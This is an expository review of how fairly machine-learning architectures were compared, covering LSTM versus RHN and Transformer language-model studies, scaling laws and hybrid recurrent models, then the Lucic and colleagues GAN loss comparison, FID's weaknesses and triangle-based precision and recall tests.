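Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. Melis and colleagues' best LSTM improved by 3 points because of its capped gate, and their tuning involved well over a thousand chances for a lucky run. The AWD-LSTM has ordinary gates and did not come from such a search. Merity and colleagues, however, compared their network only with published scores. Their 8.1-point lead over the RHN comes partly from techniques that were not applied to the RHN, and they note that weight dropping would work in other recurrent networks. Melis and colleagues did retune the RHN and the NAS cell, and neither beat the LSTM.

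A programming error or an unusually favourable set-up in one group would not explain the other group's result. But their agreement does not rule out problems common to both studies, which used the same two small corpora.

Melis and colleagues seem to have got the sizes of the 2014 LSTMs wrong, and Merity and colleagues list higher parameter counts for them. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) describes the layers without giving totals, but the medium network's layers and embeddings add up to about 20 million parameters, and *Noisin* (2018) lists the same figure.

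### Larger corpora and better-tuned LSTMs

The 2017 experiments did not settle whether an LSTM could match an RHN on Enwik8. Melis and colleagues' briefly trained LSTM scored 1.30 bits per character, and the best published RHN scored 1.27. In *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) trained a three-layer LSTM of similar size for 50 passes and got 1.232. Their LSTM also beat a newer recurrent design that combines fast- and slow-changing cells, which had scored 1.245. The LSTM's earlier deficit on this corpus was therefore not inherent in its design.

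For word prediction, Merity and colleagues used WikiText-103, which has 103 million words, over a hundred times as many as the Penn Treebank. An LSTM was inconveniently slow at this size because it must finish the full matrix multiplication for one word before starting the next. They switched to the quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), which does its matrix multiplications for all words at once and runs only a quick entry-by-entry update in order. It processed a batch 3.1 times as fast as the LSTM. After 12 hours on one graphics card, it scored a perplexity of 33.0, against 37.2 for a published convolutional network, which does not use recurrence.

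Merity and colleagues found that the QRNN matched the LSTM on words but did less well on characters. It scored 1.336 on Enwik8 with 26 million parameters, worse than the 1.30 published for an RHN with 21 million. Its rank on one kind of benchmark therefore did not predict its rank on the other. Merity and colleagues think predicting characters needs the full matrix multiplication between steps, which the QRNN lacks.

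They also advised against using the character version of the Penn Treebank, a benchmark on which they held the record. Its text contains only the 10,000 words in the word version's vocabulary, so a model can become unrealistically confident about how a word will end.

In 2019 Melis and two colleagues returned with an improved cell and a better baseline. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, let the current input x and the previous output h adjust each other before the ordinary LSTM update. They alternate between two operations, usually for five or six rounds:

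$$x \leftarrow 2\sigma(Qh)\odot x, \qquad h \leftarrow 2\sigma(Rx)\odot h$$

Each round has its own matrices Q and R. Depending on the context, a round can shrink an entry of x or as much as double it. On the Penn Treebank this Mogrifier LSTM scored 51.0, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary LSTM with the same parameter budget and tuning method. The ordinary LSTM had scored 58.3 in 2017, so it had improved by 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.6 that the new cell added. The new recipe included parameter averaging similar to the AWD-LSTM's. Someone who compared the Mogrifier with the 2017 score would have credited the cell with about twice the gain it produced.

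### The arrival of attention

Recurrent networks have to squeeze everything they retain about a text into a state of fixed size. Attention gives a network direct access to earlier positions. For the word at position t, it compares a list of numbers q, the query, with a key k for each position up to t, and returns a weighted average of the associated values v:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

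Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. Each layer of a Transformer does this in many parallel units called heads. A Transformer has no state to update from word to word, so it can train on all positions at once, but the computation needed to compare every position with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length.

Transformer-XL, a Transformer for long texts, scored 54.5 on the Penn Treebank with 24 million parameters, almost the same as the tuned LSTM's 54.6. On Enwik8 it was clearly better, reaching 1.06 bits per character with 41 million parameters, against 1.146 for a Mogrifier LSTM and 1.195 for an ordinary LSTM, each with 48 million. Melis and colleagues took the Transformer-XL scores from other groups and say this rules out a fair comparison.

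Most of that gap closed under dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps updating its parameters during the test on the text it has already predicted. The Transformer-XL then scored 1.01, the Mogrifier 1.012 and the ordinary LSTM 1.051. One plausible explanation is that the LSTMs had been missing information from earlier in the text, which dynamic evaluation supplied through the parameter updates.

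Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, added a little attention to an LSTM. Working alone with one graphics card, Merity trained a four-layer network on Enwik8. It scored 1.330 without attention, 1.076 with a single head in one layer and 1.068 with a head in each layer. The single head gave nearly all of the improvement, and a training pass took 30 minutes, compared with 67 for the version with a head in each layer. Transformers of the time had dozens or hundreds of heads. The best one in Merity's table was twice the size of Merity's network and scored 0.99.

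The drop from 1.330 to 1.076 bits per character exaggerates the effect of attention because the baseline is weak. Merity chose the settings for the version with four heads and reused them for the others with what the paper calls "zero tuning". Melis and colleagues had already reached 1.195 with a slightly smaller LSTM without attention. Compared with that result, the single attention head lowers the score by at most about 0.12, less than half of the apparent 0.25.

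Merity used the result to ask what would have happened if researchers had found it two years earlier and put their engineering effort into fast LSTMs. A popular design attracts better software and more tuning, which improve its scores and make it more popular. But the experiment is mixed evidence for the LSTM, since it suggests that a language model can keep its recurrence and do without most of its attention heads, but the network needed at least one head to get near the Transformers.

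### LSTMs against Transformers as models grow

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs with Transformers on about 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. At equal numbers of parameters outside the embeddings, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. Both designs had the same data and passage length, though that doesn't ensure they were equally well tuned. Still, bad tuning would probably make an LSTM worse throughout the passage, so the pattern suggests that LSTMs have difficulty using distant text.

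Merity and colleagues had seen signs of this difficulty in 2017. They added a cache to the AWD-LSTM, without retraining it, that stored the model's recent states and raised the probability of words that had followed similar states. Perplexity fell from 57.3 to 52.8 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 52.0 on WikiText-2. The cache especially helped with names such as "Meridian", which occurs 161 times in the WikiText-2 validation text, but it made predictions of commas and common words slightly worse. They concluded that language models of the time failed to remember recently seen words effectively. Melis and colleagues had left caches out of their 2017 comparison because they considered them largely unrelated to the relative merits of recurrent cells. That was sensible for comparing an LSTM with an RHN, but it set aside the ability to remember recent words, which later separated both from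 Transformers.

The size of the Transformer's advantage also depends on how much computation goes into training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, separate improvements that save the same proportion of computation at every scale from those that save more as scale increases. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach a certain loss and a new one needs C/10, the gain is 10. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between about 1.6 and 29 million parameters on web text and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

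$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the loss in nats per token, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Reducing the avoidable loss to ℓ takes computation proportional to ℓ^(−1/α), which is ℓ^(−14.9) for the LSTM and ℓ^(−10.8) for the Transformer. As ℓ falls, the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's grows roughly as ℓ^(−4.2). Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29 at a loss of 2.5, which fits this rule.

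By contrast, a Transformer without several later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Most of the refinements they tested cut computation by less than half, and by about the same share at every scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of training computation for notable models in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to an early form of Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7.

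The evidence for a growing gap is much stronger than the evidence for these totals, which depend on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may again have been under-tuned. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each design but took most of the LSTM's other settings from the 2017 study. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve its exponent. On the other hand, they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little distant text to use.

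A low computing budget doesn't fully explain why the two designs tied on the Penn Treebank. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the AWD-LSTM's 750 passes took about 10¹⁷ operations. On Gundlach and colleagues' web text, a Transformer would have matched an LSTM trained with that much computation while using less than a tenth as much. The repeated data probably mattered more. The AWD-LSTM was trained on the same 929,000 words 750 times, so its score depended on how well regularisation kept it from memorising them. On fresh text, the same regularisation can raise the loss. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the 2017 study's dropout settings and got a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout.

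The claim that the RHN and the NAS cell were better language models on the Penn Treebank could be tested on that corpus, and it failed. But results at that size could not show how fast each design improves with more data and computation, because designs that tie at one size can have very different scaling exponents. In 2019, Melis and colleagues argued that small corpora reveal how well a model generalises from limited data and leave enough computation to control for other factors. Those advantages are real, but Melis and colleagues also expected larger corpora to give less guidance for designing better models, and later evidence counts against that.

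The choice of baseline also matters more when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only part of their parameters for each token, each trained with more computation than the last. The efficiency of the series appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

### Recurrent layers in current language models

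Recurrence has since returned to large language models, though in forms that differ from the 1997 LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can train on many positions in parallel. Their 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every amount of computation they tested. They attribute this to the xLSTM using less computation to combine information across positions, which leaves more for a larger network. When models were the best size for the computation available, xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters had about the same loss.

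This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who left the xLSTM out of their experiments. But the comparison has a familiar weakness, in that the researchers had a stake in the newer design and their training setup may have favoured it. Several of them work at NXAI, which hosts the xLSTM code, and one, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. They trained both designs with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model, and their baseline was the Llama 2 design from 2023. However, the best Transformer size grew with computation at the same rate as in an independent study, so the baseline was not obviously defective.

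Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes two arrangements. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, and 6 attention layers, while every layer of the Falcon-H1 models runs a recurrent branch and an attention branch side by side. Researchers also compare recurrent layers within these hybrids under much tighter controls than in 2017. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares versions of a 31.6-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The versions differ only in the type of recurrent layer, apart from slight adjustments to other layers that keep the parameter counts equal.

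*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) shows in more detail what each part contributes by comparing Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, a model from the same family of training recipes. The hybrid predicts text better overall, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. The Transformer is competitive, and sometimes better, when the next token repeats something earlier in the text. In a smaller comparison at about 1 billion parameters, both models with attention predicted these repeated tokens better than a purely recurrent model did. The cache had improved the same kind of prediction for the AWD-LSTM.

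## The study that compared seven GANs on equal terms

In 2017, Lucic and colleagues at Google Brain gave seven kinds of GAN the same data, the same tuning budget and, with one exception, the same network. They concluded that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, so published improvements might come more from computation than from better algorithms. They also found no evidence that any newer method consistently outperformed the original GAN of 2014. In the 2018 NeurIPS version, they identified this baseline more exactly as the non-saturating (NS) GAN.

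The scores give good support to the point about tuning, but less to the point about the NS GAN. One newer method, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), had an average FID at or below the NS GAN's on all four data sets, and almost 14 points lower on pictures of faces.

### The seven loss functions

Lucic and colleagues compared loss functions, the formulas that the discriminator and generator are trained to minimise, whereas the language-model studies compared network designs. Below, x is a real image, x̂ a generated one, D(·) the discriminator's output and E an average over images.

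Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed two losses for the generator and one for the discriminator:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\ln D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1 - D(\hat{x}))]$$

This loss is low when D is close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for generated ones. In the minimax version (MM GAN), the generator minimises E[ln(1 − D(x̂))], which raises the loss that the discriminator minimises. In the non-saturating version, the generator minimises −E[ln D(x̂)].

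Both generator losses fall as D(x̂) rises, but their training signals differ greatly in strength. The discriminator computes its probability by applying the squashing function σ to a raw score. With respect to that score, the minimax loss has a slope of size D(x̂) and the non-saturating loss has a slope of size 1 − D(x̂). The minimax generator therefore learns most slowly when its images are worst, as they are early in training, when the discriminator spots them easily. If D(x̂) is 0.01, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so the non-saturating generator gets a signal 99 times as strong.

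Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator in the minimax game minimises 2·JS − ln 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to ln 2. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate a problem with this measure using two parallel lines. The real data lie on a vertical line, and the generated data lie on another at a horizontal distance θ. The divergence is ln 2 for every θ except zero, so the generator gets no signal that moving closer would help. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Here it is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach.

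Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance between two sets of images directly, but there is an equivalent formula:

$$W = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})]$$

The maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning that f never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. In a WGAN, the discriminator serves as f and can output any number instead of a probability. Its loss is −E[D(x)] + E[D(x̂)], and the generator's is −E[D(x̂)]. Without a limit on its slope, the discriminator could keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore clip its weights after each update, moving any weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end of that range. They call this a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit because a wide range slows training and a narrow one can make the training signal vanish. They kept it because it was simple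 and worked well.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaces clipping with a gradient penalty (GP), which gives the WGAN GP:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{x})] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla D(\tilde{x})\rVert - 1)^2\right], \qquad \tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\hat{x}$$

α is drawn at random between 0 and 1, so each x̃ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty pushes the slope at these points towards 1, and the hyperparameter λ sets the penalty's strength.

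The least-squares GAN (LSGAN) uses squared errors:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}[(D(x)-1)^2] + \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{x})^2], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}[(D(\hat{x})-1)^2]$$

The generator's signal grows as D(x̂) gets further from 1. (Lucic and colleagues' table of losses has a stray minus sign here, which would reward the discriminator for misjudging real images.) DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty to the NS GAN, applied close to the real images. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its score is the reconstruction error.

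### The design of the study

All the methods except BEGAN used the generator and discriminator of InfoGAN, an earlier model. Lucic and colleagues chose this architecture partly because none of the seven methods had been designed for it. For BEGAN, they built an autoencoder from the same kind of layers, with roughly the same number of parameters. They also trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of image generator known for blurry pictures.

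The four data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (faces of celebrities). For each method on each data set, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 100 random settings from wide ranges and train the method once with each.
2. Every five passes through the data, generate 10,000 images and compute the FID between them and 10,000 test images. Keep the lowest value from the run.
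3. Retrain the best setting 50 times with different random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation without outliers.

With the VAE included, this amounts to 3,200 search runs and 1,600 reruns. Lucic and colleagues estimate that reproducing the experiments would take 6.85 years on one Nvidia P100 graphics card.

Lucic and colleagues did a second search to simulate a researcher who can't run a full search on every data set. They drew only 50 settings, from narrower ranges they had chosen based on the Fashion-MNIST results.

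| Hyperparameter | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Adam's β₁ (momentum) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Discriminator updates per generator update | 1 or 5 | 1 |
| Batch normalisation in the discriminator | On or off | On or off (off for WGAN GP and DRAGAN) |
| Clipping limit (WGAN) | 0.001 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Penalty strength λ (WGAN GP, DRAGAN) | 0.1 to 100 | 0.1 to 10 |
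| Balance γ (BEGAN) | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

A search of 100 random settings is small compared with the 1,500 guided trials that Melis and colleagues ran on one LSTM. If good settings fill 5 percent of the search space, 100 draws have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of hitting at least one. If they fill only 1 percent, the chance drops to 63 percent. An extra hyperparameter, such as the WGAN's clipping limit, probably makes good settings rarer. In the published version, Lucic and colleagues say they also tried Bayesian optimisation, the kind of guided search that Melis and colleagues used, and got comparable results. They later say that a carefully tuned version would have required too much computation for the study.

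### Scores at different tuning budgets

The best of 100 runs says nothing about how hard it was to find. Lucic and colleagues therefore plotted the lowest FID that a researcher could expect from a budget of k settings, for values of k from 5 to about 70. They did not have to train anything more for this, because they used the bootstrap:

1. Take the 100 FID scores from a method's search.
2. Draw k of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and note the lowest.
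3. Repeat this 5,000 times, then take the mean and standard deviation of the lowest scores.

Suppose a method had only three results, 50, 60 and 90, where the lowest is best. The expected best score with a budget of one is their average, 66.7. With a budget of two, there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. The lower score is 50 in five of them, 60 in three and 90 in one, so the expected best is 57.8. The larger budget improves the reported score by about 9 points without any change to the method.

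A "bad" method can overtake a "good" one if it gets more runs. Suppose 10 percent of the good method's settings reach an FID below 60, but only 3 percent of the bad method's do. Ten runs of the good method have a 65 percent chance of reaching such a score at least once, and the bad method needs 35 runs for the same chance. A group that ran the bad method 50 times and the good one ten times would probably publish the wrong ranking. Lucic and colleagues observed such reversals over much of the interesting range of scores. They conclude that reporting only the lowest FID is meaningless, and recommend comparing the whole distribution of best scores at a fixed budget.

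These curves are less reliable at their right-hand end. At a budget of 70, the single best of the 100 runs turns up in about half of the resamples, since 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ is 0.505. The expected score there depends heavily on one lucky run, and the bootstrap can't show what a fresh set of 100 settings would have produced.

The curves are also hard to reconcile with part of the paper's summary. Its authors say that differences between algorithms matter less as the budget grows, but in the 2017 version they also say that with fewer than about 15 settings, all the methods reach a similar lowest FID. At such small budgets, the results are too scattered to show whether the methods are equally good. Even after the full search, the methods' average scores on CelebA ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, a much wider spread than random seeds could explain. The claim of similar scores fits MNIST better, where five of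 the seven GANs finished between 6.7 and 9.8.

### The NS GAN against the WGAN

These are the published scores, with the standard deviation over the reruns. Lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
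| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

The WGAN's mean score is lower, and therefore better, than the NS GAN's on every dataset. On MNIST the difference is only 0.1, which is effectively a tie. On CIFAR-10 the WGAN leads by 3.3 points, and if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random WGAN run would beat a random NS GAN run about 87 percent of the time. Its leads of 5.0 points on Fashion-MNIST and 13.7 on CelebA are large compared with the spread between seeds. The WGAN GP beat the NS GAN by even more on CelebA, 25 points, but was far behind it on MNIST.

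No method clearly beat the NS GAN on every data set, but the WGAN never did worse than it and often did better. Whether that counts as "consistently outperforms" depends on the definition, but someone choosing a loss function would probably want to know it.

The 2017 version had slightly different scores and a stronger claim. In it, Lucic and colleagues wrote that many algorithms were said to be better than the original GAN but that they had found no evidence for this across all data sets. They added that the NS GAN had the best FID on MNIST, which was true of their scores at the time, by 0.1.

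| Data set | NS GAN, 2017 | WGAN, 2017 | NS GAN, 2018 | WGAN, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.6 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| CelebA | 58.0 | 42.9 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The published version reverses the order on MNIST and drops the passage about the original GAN from the conclusion. Its abstract compares the other methods with "the non-saturating GAN" instead of "the original one". This correction was necessary because the 2014 paper had proposed two GANs, and the WGAN clearly beat the minimax one on all four data sets in both versions of the study.

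One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Lucic and colleagues' paper pointed out that the WGAN or the WGAN GP seemed to have the lowest FID on every data set, and that the discussion of the results didn't mention it. Lucic and colleagues still don't mention this in the published discussion, where they write that no algorithm clearly dominates the others. A second reviewer called the conclusions too strong, and repeated this after reading the authors' reply. This reviewer thought the experiments showed that average performance across data sets was similar, but not that every GAN can reach the same best score on each one. Even the similarity of the averages is debatable, since they run from 31.2 for the WGAN to 44.9 for the LSGAN over the four data sets, although a few very bad runs on CIFAR-10 inflate the LSGAN's figure. The second reviewer still thought the paper worth publishing, because others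 could build on its method.

### What the authors could reply

The standard deviations in the table measure only how much the score varies when one setting is retrained with new seeds. Repeating the search with 100 different settings might turn up a much better or worse winner, and a 3-point lead on CIFAR-10 could easily depend on this kind of luck.

The two versions of the paper give a rough idea of how much more the scores can vary. BEGAN's score on Fashion-MNIST went from 33.2 to 22.9, a change of about ten points, though the quoted standard deviations are around one. The WGAN GP's score on MNIST went from 8.9 to 20.3. The published version doesn't explain these changes, which could come from a new search, a change in the code or both. Either way, the WGAN GP's failure on MNIST looks less like a fixed property of the method. But the WGAN still led the NS GAN by at least 5 points on Fashion-MNIST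 and CelebA in both versions.

Lucic and colleagues found that the narrow ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST also worked for the NS GAN on the other data sets, whereas the WGAN was more sensitive to the change. This gives the NS GAN a practical advantage, since someone with little computation may prefer a method that needs no new search even if its FID is a few points worse. However, the narrow ranges may have made the WGAN look more fragile than it is. They allowed only one discriminator update per generator update and a learning rate of at least 0.0001. Arjovsky and colleagues had used five updates and a learning rate of 0.00005, and their clipping limit of 0.01 was at the edge of the narrow range. They argue that a WGAN's discriminator should be trained as fully as possible because this makes its signal more reliable.

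The best evidence for the paper's main claim comes from a side experiment with the WGAN. Using the recommended hyperparameters and the Adam optimizer, Lucic and colleagues got an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. With RMSProp, the optimizer that Arjovsky and colleagues had used, the scores were 161.2 and 216.3. After the full search, the WGAN reached 55.2 and 41.3. Tuning therefore improved on the Adam scores by 99 points on CIFAR-10 and 57 on CelebA, while switching from a tuned NS GAN to a tuned WGAN gained 3 and 14. The recommended settings came from a different network and a data set of bedroom photographs, so a poor result was likely. But if a researcher had used them for a quick WGAN baseline, almost any new method would have looked like a large improvement.

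This also answers the second reviewer, who wondered whether the recommended settings might already be close to the best. For the WGAN, at least, they were far from good enough. Lucic and colleagues objected that no recommendations exist for many data sets, and that starting from recommended settings would favour popular methods that many people had already tuned.

### What FID misses

All of these rankings depend on FID, so Lucic and colleagues tested the score. They first compared 10,000 real images from the training data with 10,000 from the test data. A perfect measure would give zero. FID gave 1.25 on MNIST, 2.27 on CelebA, 2.60 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.19 on CIFAR-10.

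This happens because two random samples never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and FID counts every difference as distance. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 10,000 images. The error shrinks as samples grow, so an FID from 10,000 images isn't comparable with one from the 50,000 used when FID was introduced. The error matters less within a single study, because it affects all the methods in much the same way. Scores from repeated samples also varied little, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03.

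FID did well in a test for missing variety. When Lucic and colleagues removed some of the ten classes from one set of real images, the score got much worse. This is an advantage over the older Inception Score, which uses only the class probabilities p(y|x) that an image classifier assigns to generated images:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(y \mid \hat{x}) \,\|\, p(y)\right)\right]\right)$$

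KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The score is high when the classifier assigns each image to a class with high confidence and all classes appear equally often. With ten classes, the maximum is 10. A generator that can produce only one image per class could reach this maximum, but its FID would be bad.

When Lucic and colleagues recalculated the CelebA scores with VGG, a different image classifier, the ranking changed only slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.9 with the usual FID. But both networks were trained on ImageNet, so they may miss the same flaws. Lucic and colleagues left open whether the ranking would hold with a network trained for a different task. This question is especially relevant to MNIST, because features learned from colour photographs may be poorly suited to judging handwritten digits.

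The most serious weakness of FID is that it can't detect memorisation. A "memory GAN" that simply reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly, since those images have nearly the same mean and covariance as the test images. Its FID on MNIST would be about 1.25, far better than that of any of the seven methods. Perplexity on a test text avoids this problem, because a language model that has only memorised its training text will assign low probabilities to new sentences.

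Lucic and colleagues also used FID on the test images to choose the best setting and when to stop training, without separate validation data. This would normally be a serious flaw, but it probably did little harm to the ranking here, because the choice of images changes FID by only a few hundredths of a point and the gaps between methods are much larger. The scores are still a little better than the same models would get on fresh images.

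FID scores are also hard to compare between papers. *Mimicry* (2020), which presents a software library for GAN research, describes comparisons as difficult even with the same metric, because frameworks, training conditions and evaluation methods differ. Resizing can also affect the score, because images have to be resized to fit the Inception network and software libraries do this in different ways. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists clean-fid, a program created in 2021 to calculate FID with proper resizing and quantisation (the rounding of pixel values).

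### Precision and recall on triangles

Lucic and colleagues made a data set of small greyscale pictures of triangles to measure what FID can't. With this data set, they could tell whether a generated image was right. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to some real triangle, and recall is the share of test triangles that the generator can produce. A generator that makes perfect copies of one triangle has high precision and very low recall, while one that produces every kind of triangle with wobbly sides has high recall and low precision.

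Precision requires the distance from a generated image to the nearest possible triangle. Lucic and colleagues search for that triangle by gradient descent, moving its corners to reduce the sum of the squared pixel differences, and they start from several random triangles in case one search gets stuck. The image counts as correct if the remaining difference is below 0.75. For recall, they take a test triangle x and look for the random numbers z that bring the generator G closest to it:

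$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert x - G(z) \rVert^2$$

The generator's parameters stay fixed during this search. If the best image it finds is within 0.75 of x, the generator has recalled that triangle. They use 1,024 images for each measure and combine precision P and recall R into a single F₁ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This average stays close to the lower of the two values. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F₁ of 0.45. The memory GAN would have perfect precision on this test but poor recall unless the test triangles closely resembled those it had stored.

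Many of the methods had trouble with this apparently easy task. When Lucic and colleagues chose settings by F₁, the NS GAN and the WGAN reached both high precision and high recall. DRAGAN and the WGAN GP did not reach high recall, and BEGAN did badly. In the 2017 version, the NS GAN had the best F₁. A NeurIPS reviewer also saw the NS GAN as a clear winner in the plot and asked why the text said so little about this result.

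The result favours the NS GAN, and it shows that a good FID on faces doesn't guarantee good coverage of a simple set of shapes. It is weaker evidence about the WGAN, which also did well. The test has weaknesses too. Gradient descent may fail to find a z that exists, so a triangle that the generator can draw counts as missing. A loss function that makes the generator harder to search would then appear to have poor recall. The threshold is also strict. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single pixel that is black instead of white adds 1 to the squared difference and makes an otherwise perfect triangle fail. Lucic and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0, and they recommend the test as a supplement to FID.

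### One network and small images

A shared network keeps differences in design from distorting the comparison, but it also limits what the results show. One reviewer suggested the more modest conclusion that, for this network and these data sets, the choice of loss function made no significant difference. Another asked whether results from a single architecture were general enough. Lucic and colleagues added a limitations section to the published version, where they say that more complex and higher-resolution images might need much larger networks, which could widen the gaps between methods. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 and 32 pixels wide.

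Using a single network also meant that the study couldn't test one of Arjovsky and colleagues' main arguments for the WGAN, that it needs less careful network design. An advantage on badly designed networks would not appear in a comparison on one well-tried network. Besides better images, they also claimed that the WGAN's training is more stable and that its loss tracks image quality, so researchers can see whether training is working.

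Scores for every method varied greatly across the 100 random settings, and Lucic and colleagues found no method significantly more stable than the rest. This counts against a general claim that the WGAN is easier to train. The averages in the table are a less reliable guide to stability because they leave out outliers. In the 2017 version, up to 20 percent of the LSGAN's reruns on MNIST failed to produce anything useful, and its mean of 8.5 excludes them.

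Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may be significantly better under conditions they did not explore. They released their code and trained models. In a later study, four of the five researchers compared GANs that used different network architectures.

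## Later GAN comparisons and a simplified modern GAN

In later comparisons, GANs improved most when researchers limited how steeply the discriminator's output could vary or used better networks. The choice of loss usually made less difference to FID. But one newer loss greatly increased the variety of images in a small test, and its advocates argue that it also made a better network possible.

### Normalisation, penalties and architectures

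Lucic and colleagues had compared losses on a single small network. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, also varied the network and the method of controlling the discriminator. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of images 128 pixels wide, one of 30,000 celebrity faces and one of about 3 million bedrooms. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they changed one feature at a time.

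One way to control the discriminator is the gradient penalty from the WGAN GP. Another is spectral normalisation, a technique from 2018 that divides each weight matrix W by the largest factor by which it can stretch any input v:

$$W \leftarrow W \Big/ \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wv \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

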